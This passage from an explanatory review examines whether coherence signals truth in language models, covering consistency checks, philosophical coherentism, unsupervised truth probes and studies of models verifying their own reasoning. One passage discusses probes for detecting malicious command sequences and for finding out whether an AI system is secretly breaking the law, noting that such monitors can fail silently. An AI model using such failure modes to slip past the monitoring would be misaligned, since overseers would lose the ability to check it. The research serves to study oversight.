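Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test the causal claim more directly in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They first asked various models about real events and checked ten logical relations among the answers. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. Models with fewer violations again tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the relationship depended on the check. The check that best predicted accuracy was that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability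 of Q given P, should equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, where the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that made GPT-4o-mini more consistent. Before answering, it prompted the model with logically related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent with one another. This reduced violations of the rules used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy. The researchers point out that a forecaster could pass several of the checks, including negation, by answering 50% to every question, but they expect that passing many different checks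 at once would be difficult without a consistent picture of the world. That is plausible, but their experiments with GPT-4o-mini used only three of the ten checks.

Incoherence shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. For example, Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested two models that return probabilities instead of text, the commercial product Jev and the small open model Laya. One task was to sort users' requests into 150 specific intents, grouped into ten broad domains. A model can give probabilities for all 150 intents directly, or it can give a probability for each domain and for each intent within that domain, which a program then multiplies. A coherent model would give the same probabilities both ways, but neither model did.

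Replacing the direct answers with the two-step ones makes the intent probabilities agree with the domain probabilities. This lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3 points. On two other collections of questions, accuracy again fell for Jev and rose for Laya. A user could not have used the size of the disagreement to decide which answers to keep.

### Coherent and wrong

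A forecaster can also be perfectly coherent and completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No gambler can guarantee a profit against this forecaster, because the gambler's bets pay off if anything else happens but not if the prediction comes true. Someone certain that every stock will halve is just as coherent. At most one of them is right, and comparing their coherence gives no reason to prefer either.

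A milder version of the problem affects comparisons between real systems. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) point out that confidence can look like coherence, because a system whose answers are all close to 0 or 1 has less room to violate the negation rule. They found that Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation missed adding up to 1 by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.293 for the language model Qwen3.8-27B when they read its probabilities from the first word of its answer. To check whether a difference in confidence explained the gap, they repeated the comparison on pairs where both systems gave the statement a similar probability, and the gap remained.

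Philosophers call the case of the two dogmatists the *alternative systems* objection to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most coherentists respond by giving a special role to some beliefs that are close to experience, which for a forecaster might be beliefs about yesterday's prices. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that coherence alone is enough to justify a belief. A language model that only reads text also has no obvious equivalent of direct observation.

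Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making beliefs more coherent can make them less likely to be true. The encyclopedia explains their argument with an example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These reports fit together badly because most birds fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both reports can be true.

Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo. Half of them are birds. Of the birds, 20 cannot fly, and 10 of those are penguins. None of the other 500 animals can fly. Before anyone reports anything, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird and a penguin is 1%. Adding the statement that Tweety is a penguin makes the set of statements more coherent but half as likely to be entirely true. Adding a statement never makes the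 whole set more likely to be true, because the new statement could be false.

The usual reply is that the calculation leaves out some evidence, namely that three people made these reports. Suppose that Jane would call a bird a bird with probability 0.8 and any other animal a bird with probability 0.2, and that Carl is equally reliable about flying. Rick would call a penguin a penguin with probability 0.8, but another animal a penguin with probability only 0.01, because he could name so many other animals. After Jane's and Carl's reports, the probability that both are right is about 7.5%. After Rick also reports, the probability that all three are right is 76%. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that a larger and more coherent set can be more probable in this way.

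The reply depends on where the extra statement comes from. Suppose Rick never spoke, and a system that had heard only Jane and Carl made up "Tweety is a penguin" because it would reconcile their reports. The system would have said this whether or not it was true, so the fact that it did is not evidence. The probability that all three statements are true is then about 3.8%, half the probability that the first two are both true. Klein and Warfield's argument therefore still applies to a model that generates its own explanations to make its beliefs fit together.

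### Limits on any measure of coherence

The Dutch-book score measures whether probabilities obey the rules of probability. Philosophers have also tried to measure how strongly statements support one another, so that the story that mentions the penguin would score higher than the story without it. Tomoji Shogenji's measure (1999) divides the probability that all the statements are true by what that probability would be if the statements were unrelated. If two witnesses make the same statement, the result is 1 divided by the statement's probability, so agreement on an unlikely statement counts as more coherent than agreement on a likely one.

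A more coherent pair of statements is not always more trustworthy. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right 70% of the time, whether the statement they report on is true or false. If they agree on a statement that had a 50% probability beforehand, Shogenji's measure of coherence is 2, and the statement's probability rises to 84%. If the statement had a 10% probability, the measure is 10, but the probability rises only to 38%. Olsson proved in 2005 that any measure that gives different scores to such cases of agreement will rank some of them wrongly, depending on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable.

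One could object that it is unfair to compare a surprising statement with an ordinary one. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had already proved a similar result in 2003 without doing so. They compared sets of three statements that were equally likely to be entirely true beforehand, with independent and equally reliable witnesses. Which set is more probable after the witnesses have spoken can still depend on how reliable they are. Here is an example with invented numbers:

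| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true beforehand | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
| All three false | 70% | 0% |
| All true, after good witnesses confirm them | 83% | **92%** |
| All true, after poor witnesses confirm them | **35%** | 31% |

One witness confirms each statement. Good witnesses are ten times as likely to confirm a true statement as a false one, and poor witnesses are only twice as likely. Because good witnesses seldom confirm a false statement, the main risk with them is a set containing exactly one error, which is possible only in Set 1. Poor witnesses often confirm false statements, which gives Set 1 an advantage because, when it is wrong, it usually requires three false confirmations, while Set 2 requires only two.

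A measure of coherence is calculated only from the statements, without regard to how reliable the witnesses are. If it ranks Set 1 higher, it is wrong when the witnesses are reliable, and if it ranks Set 2 higher, it is wrong when they are unreliable. A better formula will not solve this, because the statements don't contain information about the witnesses' reliability.

These proofs show that coherence cannot be an infallible guide, but it could still be a useful one. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that the more coherent of two sets is usually more probable, for almost all the measures of coherence that philosophers have seriously proposed. Olsson also accepts that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. Some philosophers hope to save the claim that more coherent sets are more probable by holding more things equal in the comparison. According to the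 encyclopedia, this could make the claim trivial, since with enough held equal it would be true by definition.

### Three witnesses who agree

The strongest argument for coherence comes from agreement between sources that could not have influenced one another. The philosopher C. I. Lewis observed in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses become convincing if they independently tell the same story. If they were wrong, they would probably be wrong in different ways.

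Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and three sources that are each right 70% of the time all say that it is true. If the sources are independent, they will all say so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 when the statement is true, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 when it is false. The statement is therefore true with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If the second and third sources merely copied the first, their agreement was certain, and the probability stays at 70%. The same calculation for less reliable sources gives:

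| Each source is right | Probability if independent | Probability if copies |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 93% | 70% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 23% | 40% |

Agreement among sources makes a statement more likely to be true if the sources are usually right, makes no difference if they are no better than a coin toss, and counts against the statement if they are usually wrong. Even occasional copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If the other two sources copy the first in one case out of five, and all three are independent otherwise, the 93% falls to 84%. If they copy in half of all cases, it falls to 76%.

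Sources are "independent" here if, once we know whether the statement is true, learning what one source said doesn't change the probability of what another will say. The philosopher Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement between independent witnesses could make a story credible even if each witness had no credibility at all. The middle row of the table shows why this fails under that definition. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer points out that he once used the same reasoning against coherentism and that it needed this assumption about independence. He now prefers a weaker definition, under which agreement between individually worthless witnesses can raise the probability of what they say. But according to the encyclopedia, his conditions allow this but don't ensure it.

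A single network's judgements mostly resemble copies of one another, because they all come from the same weights, which were trained on the same texts. A mistaken belief about whales can therefore affect its answer to every question about whales. The resemblance is clearest when a question is repeated. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, all five answers were identical for 95% of the questions, and averaging the answers made the model only slightly more coherent. Because the judgements share a source, REFLEX can also count one mistake twice when it tests both a statement and its negation.

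But the judgements are not exact copies of one another, because models sometimes contradict themselves. A network may have learned that sparrows are birds from one set of texts and that sparrows are animals from another. If the errors in those texts are unrelated, the agreement between the two beliefs is some evidence that they are right. It is weaker evidence if the second set of texts drew on the first, and the network has no record of which texts it learned each belief from. In this example, the result is probably between 70% and 93%, and nobody can be more precise without knowing how often the errors coincide.

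This also explains why incoherence is more informative than coherence. If judgements contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, however they arose. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, unless someone has shown that they could easily have differed.

### Searching for truth inside a network

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used consistency to look for truth directly in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They reasoned that a network trained on human writing may repeat human mistakes in its output while representing the truth internally. They argued that truth has a structure few other features share, because a statement and its negation always have opposite truth values.

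Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the network's activations for each. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, to remove the difference due to the answer word itself. A *probe*, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, then takes a weighted sum of the resulting activations and converts it into a probability that the text is true.

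Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce two penalties, without using the correct answers. The first penalty is the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. The second is the square of the smaller probability, which prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04. If it gives 0.5 to both, they are 0 and 0.25. If it gives 1 and 0, both penalties are zero.

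The researchers tested the method on ten collections of questions. Averaged over five models, it was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. They left a sixth model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the same collections. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's probe stayed above 80%.

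However, consistency does not show which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one. Swapping the probabilities of each statement and its negation leaves the penalties almost the same but reverses every answer, so correct ones become wrong. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the more accurate labelling, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to identify the true group in principle, using statements joined by "and".

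Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the condition as well as truth does. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text whenever the question contains the letter "k", and do the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and the smaller one is always 0, so both penalties are zero. This is the same problem as with the two dogmatists, but with a coherent system for every yes-or-no property a question could have.

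The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them, so Burns and colleagues could reply that truth is the feature that training finds in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the language model Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

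In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of classifying the review. Ordinary text is full of people's opinions, so a probe that seems to detect the network's knowledge might instead be detecting its prediction of what some person would say.

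Consistency may not have been responsible for the original success. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation from Burns and colleagues' own results in which a standard statistical technique did 97–98% as well. That technique finds the direction in which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most, and it has no penalty for inconsistency. Most of the original method's success seems to have come from comparing the two texts, with truth often being the most prominent difference left between them.

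*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito and colleagues (2024), proposes removing the distractions by sorting the pairs of texts into groups with similar activations and subtracting the averages separately within each group. If the "Banana" texts form one group and the "Shed" texts another, this should remove the difference between them. It is less clear how the method would help with a distraction that doesn't divide the texts into neat groups.

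Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, comparing contrast-consistent search with other probes and with prompting methods on two Llama 3.1 models. On mathematics problems, mentioning that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The methods thus seem to follow whichever feature is most salient to the model.

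The researchers found the same pattern in political statements from a fact-checking website. When asked whether the statements were correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also overconfident about questions with no objective answer. On a mixture of mathematics problems and statements about what governments ought to do, they were roughly as confident about the political statements as the mathematics.

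Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, in the hope that at least some would track truth, and tried adding correct answers to some easy questions. Both methods helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. One of the better results came from a probe that relied on outside answers alone. They trained it on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested whether it could distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With the larger Llama model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, no other method scored above 75%. With the smaller model, the same probe scored only 67%.

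Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the correct answers. They warn that someone using such a method without them, for example to find out whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways people would miss, might see no sign of failure until the damage was done.

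## Can language models find the mistakes in their own reasoning?

Researchers can ask a language model which steps are wrong in a solution it wrote earlier. To measure how accurate its judgments are, they collect a model's reasoning steps on problems with known answers, have experts or a program mark the wrong steps, and compare those marks with the model's judgments.

Suppose a model has written 200 steps, of which 40 are bad. It flags 40 steps, but only 24 of these are among the bad ones:

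| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad steps | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Good steps | 16 | 144 | 160 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged steps that are bad, and *recall* is the share of bad steps that the model flags. Both are 24 out of 40 here, or 60%, but they can differ widely. A model that flagged only ten steps, all of them bad, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%.

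Discarding the flagged steps leaves 160, of which 16 are bad, so the bad share falls from 20% to 10%, but 16 good steps are also lost. The model's verdicts are correct for 168 of the 200 steps, or 84%, compared with 80% for a judge that never flagged anything, which would be correct for only the 160 good steps.

A model can also state how confident it is in each verdict. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. The model above is right in 60% of its flags, so those flags are well calibrated if it is 60% confident in each one and overconfident if it is 95% confident. Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful. If 20% of steps are bad, a model that gave every step a 20% chance of being bad would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it could not tell bad steps from good ones.

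The same arithmetic applies to whole answers. Suppose the 200 items are attempts at one problem, and 160 are correct. If the model keeps only the 160 attempts that pass its own check, and 144 of those are correct, the share of correct attempts rises from 80% to 90%. This 10-point gain is the *generation-verification gap*, the improvement in a model's results when it filters its outputs using its own judgements. The gap is zero if the model accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, and negative if it rejects correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones. Researchers call a model that judges answers a *verifier*.

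### Asking a model to reconsider

By 2023, several groups had reported large gains from having models review and revise their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these experiments. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in view, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense:

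| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, as in the earlier experiments, the process stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. The model could therefore try again after a wrong answer but could never change a correct answer to a wrong one.

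Even random guessing would raise scores under this arrangement. Each common-sense question has five options. Suppose a system gets 75.8% right at first and, whenever the key shows it is wrong, picks at random from the options it has not yet tried. With two more tries among the four remaining options, it will find the correct one half the time, which raises its score to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so nearly all of its gain could have come from the key. GPT-4 gained less than random guessing would have, perhaps because it more often stuck to its first answer. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the answer key has little reason to ask the model.

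Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options in the common-sense questions are fairly plausible, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards a different one.

The evidence that reviewing does harm is weaker for the better models. Huang and colleagues tested these models on only 200 questions from each of the two collections, and the wording of the request mattered. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. The safer conclusion is that reviewing did not help.

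Other earlier gains came from instructions that were in the request for a revision but missing from the original question. Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first request on a task of writing text that meets set requirements. The model then scored 81.8%, and reviewing its work lowered the score to 75.1%.

They also tested a method in which three copies of a model debate their answers to the mathematics problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses in total, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Voting doesn't require judging any reasoning. It works when a model's wrong answers differ from one another and its correct ones match, as often happens with slips in arithmetic.

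### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Reviewing an answer involves finding the mistake and correcting it, and a model might fail at either. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and keeping track of shuffled objects. At least three people looked for the first mistake in each solution and agreed almost perfectly, except in a bracket-matching task, where a program did most of the marking.

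In one example, PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. The fourth step of its solution left out "hypochlorite", but the final answer included the word and was correct. As with the schoolchild's 16/64, checking only the answer would have missed the mistake.

The researchers then asked five models to name the first bad step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% of its verdicts exactly right. PaLM 2 got fewer than 25% right, however it was asked. Only PaLM 2 was judging its own work, so its result is the test of self-assessment, while GPT-4's shows how well a stronger model could judge another model's reasoning.

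Asking about each step separately helped GPT-4 find more mistakes, but it also produced more false alarms. This is to be expected, since each extra question is another chance to flag something. A model that wrongly flags 5% of good steps will flag at least one step in about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake, Tyen and colleagues told it where the first one was. The model kept everything before that point, generated new versions of the bad step until one differed from the original, and continued from there. This repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a randomly chosen step repaired only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped.

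This is a little less than an ability to correct mistakes. An external oracle had done the harder part by locating the mistake, and PaLM 2 only had to produce a different step, without explaining what was wrong with the original. The procedure also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been correct. On the task with shuffled objects, it repaired 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of correct ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that at these rates, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%, because it would have so many correct answers to spoil.

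They also trained a smaller model to locate mistakes, testing it on each of the five tasks after training it on marked solutions from the other four. It did better than PaLM 2 on four tasks but never got more than 38% right. They estimate that, on most tasks, the judge must be right about 60% to 70% of the time for the procedure to correct more answers than it spoils.

### Puzzles that a program can check

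Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a diagram so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the familiar words replaced, so an action might be called "succumb".

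GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate request, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a program did the judging. The table shows how many of 100 puzzles of each kind ended with a correct solution:

| Puzzle | Single answer | GPT-4 judges | Program judges | Up to 25 fresh tries, program judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
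| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

The program is an external oracle, but using it is fairer than using an answer key. It needs only the rules of the puzzle, so it would also work on a new puzzle that nobody had solved.

GPT-4's poor results in graph colouring show that a judge's accuracy can be misleading. It judged 500 proposed colourings with 72.4% accuracy, but it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. A judge that rejected everything would have been 76.4% accurate. GPT-4 therefore repeatedly discarded correct colourings and replaced them with worse ones. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong.

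Blocksworld was the exception. GPT-4 rejected only 15% of the correct plans and accepted 19% of the wrong ones, and judging its own plans raised its score from 40 to 55. But in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logical structure, GPT-4 rejected 97% of the correct plans. Its success with ordinary blocks seems to have depended on familiar words rather than a grasp of the structure.

In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question afresh until the program accepted a solution or the tries ran out. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and checking them reliably, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Their results support this for three of the puzzles. In Blocksworld, however, the score was 87 when the program identified the first error in each plan and 60 when it reported only that the plan was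 wrong.

### When checking is easier than answering

Many researchers had expected self-checking to work because a solution is often easier to check than to find. In Sudoku, the standard example, solving a puzzle may require trying many combinations, while checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and block.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much models gain from this difference. For each problem, they took 128 answers from a model, had the same model judge each one, and compared the answers it accepted with the full set. The models had been trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

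On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model got 8.8% of its answers right. Of the answers it accepted, 25.8% were right. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from judging their own answers, though the puzzles were just as easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models could not reason well enough to check the answers correctly.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia cannot work it out by examining the answer "Sydney". A model that has learned that the capital is Sydney will give that answer and then mark it correct when checking, because both responses depend on the same learned error.

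Mathematics falls in between. Medium and large models gained a few points by checking their answers to school problems, and Song and colleagues found that larger models achieved a larger share of the possible improvement. The largest Qwen-2 model gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points with each of three ways of asking it to judge its answers, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gain to 3.7 points. The model evidently didn't make exactly the same mistakes with each way of asking.

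With facts, however, models may be better at judging answers than at producing them. In a more recent study, *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and they remained better at recognising it after further training on unrelated facts. Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

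These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' because Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. GPT-5.4 may reject a made-up score and still approve one that it misremembers. A model's ability to reject other people's mistakes therefore does not show that it can reject its own.

Davidson and colleagues also trained models on updated versions of facts they had already learned, such as who holds an office. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check a statement, they could accept both the new answer and the old one. The training texts contained no statement that the old answer had become false. A system like this no longer gives the outdated answer but has not learned to judge it wrong, so it could still approve reasoning that depends on it.

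### Do models favour their own answers?

A model may have the same blind spots when it judges an answer as when it wrote it, so a different model might be a better judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 openly available models on nine problem sets. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family (such as larger and smaller versions of Llama 3), and those of models in other families.

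The researchers measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example of 200 attempts, the benefit is 90% minus 80%, or 10 points. They then had models retry problems, up to ten times, until a judge accepted an answer, and confirmed that the measure predicts real improvements.

Models gained least from judging their own answers and most when models from other families judged them. Models that were better at solving problems did not improve their own results any more by checking them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, though they were more useful as judges of other families' answers. Similarly, training in step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35 points on average but reduced the benefit of having them check their own answers.

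One explanation is that the stronger models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 and 73% by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that corrects mistakes as it works will leave mainly the ones it can't detect, so a second check will find little even if the first worked well. A small gain from checking a finished answer is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot find its own mistakes.

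Lu and colleagues also suspect that models are biased towards familiar reasoning, and support this by comparing different models. They represented each solution's content as a list of numbers, and used these lists to measure how similar two models' solutions were. The more similar the solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers.

This may not be favouritism. Two models with similar training may have learned the same errors, so each will accept wrong answers from the other that it would have given itself. Rewriting a wrong solution in another model's style, while keeping the mistake, could help separate the two explanations. If the judge still accepted the solution, a shared error would be the more likely cause, but if the judge now rejected it, the original style had probably affected the first verdict. The same doubt applies to a finding by Song and colleagues,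 whose models most often gave their own mathematics answers 10 out of 10, because the models may have scored other models' answers just as highly.

A judge from another model family isn't fully independent either. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about past closing values of the S&P 500 index. Each model was right over 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have by chance.

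Lu and colleagues also found larger benefits for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about common sense or specialised science. Matrix multiplication requires no factual knowledge, but it also benefited less because the models had no quicker way to check the result than to redo the calculation.

### Newer tests of steps and whole attempts

Researchers have also built harder tests of whether models can find bad steps. *ProcessBench* (2024) consists mainly of competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. It has 3,400 cases in which people have marked the errors, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). A model has to name the earliest bad step or say that every step is correct. *ProcessBench* counts only the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps are wrong if they follow properly from a false one.

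A judge can't score well by giving the same verdict every time. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that the score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either number is low. A judge that approves every solution scores zero because it misses every error, while one that correctly judges 90% of the flawed solutions and 50% of the flawless ones scores 64%.

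In the original tests, the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found errors about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both did worse than o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that reasoning training improves the judgement of other models' work, since ProcessBench supplies the solutions along with the problems. All three models are old by 2026 standards, so their ranking is better evidence of the value of reasoning than of what current models can do.

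*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's work, even when they were given a correct solution. A correct solution may not reveal the error because the student may have taken a different route, and the model then has to decide which differences are mistakes.

A separate model trained to score steps can do this job instead, but it needs good training examples. In the September 2026 experiments on ProcessBench, a scorer that learned from automatically guessed labels did very badly. The best scorer had learned from a large number of additional labels for individual steps. Such a scorer needs no oracle while it is in use, but much of its skill comes from the oracle that supplied its training labels.

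*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to get better verdicts from existing models without training them. A model compares two complete attempts at a task, such as repairing a program, and scores each on a 20-level scale. Normally a user sees only the model's most probable score for each attempt, and the two attempts often tie. They tied in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI system carries out by typing commands into a computer.

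Kwok and colleagues instead average all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives each of two attempts a 51% chance of deserving 15, with the remaining 49% on 14 for the first attempt and on 16 for the second. Both would ordinarily receive 15, but their averages are 14.51 and 15.49, so the second attempt ranks higher.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on pairs of attempts, one successful and one not. Replacing the coarsest scoring scale with the 20-level one raised the share of pairs in which it preferred the successful attempt from 73.1% to 77.5%. In a separate comparison, judging each attempt by three criteria and combining the scores gave 78.3%, while no single criterion gave more than 76.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was useful as a judge, but it chose the wrong attempt in more than a fifth of comparisons.

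In one pair of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 had to rewrite a slow database query to run faster while returning the same results. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed attempt, it never made that comparison on the real database. Gemini noticed the difference but expressed only a cautious preference, which a coarse score could easily have hidden.

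Another company's model made these judgements, and it judged whole attempts, so they don't show that a model can find the bad steps in its own reasoning. Kwok and colleagues describe the finer scores as better calibrated, but they measured how well the scores separate successful attempts from failed ones. A judge could rank every pair correctly and still give failed attempts 18 out of 20, and a user with only one attempt couldn't tell from the score that it had failed.

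## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

When a language model finds a mistake in one of its answers, the weights that produced the mistake stay the same. Deductive Closure Training changes them by training the model on statements that a program has sorted into a consistent set. Other methods train the model on its verdicts about its own answers and proofs, usually through *reinforcement learning*. The model produces several outputs, each output gets a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The results depend heavily on how much of the reward comes from outside the model.

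### Practice in judging, with an answer key

A model trained on mathematics usually attempts each problem several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the answer key. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead showed a model a problem with one of its own recent answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and rewarded the model when its verdict agreed with the key. The model received no reward for solving problems. Half of the answers in each round were correct, so it could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

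The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model in both ways and tested them on six collections of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy, and the average length of a solution in tokens (words or fragments of words):

| Model | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to judge | Length, trained to answer | Length, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
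| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, the models that had practised only judging solved about as many problems as the others, with much shorter solutions, but some of their individual scores were lower. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the largest model scored 11.7% after practising judging and 18.1% after practising answering. Alternating between the two kinds of practice gave the smallest and largest models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3%.

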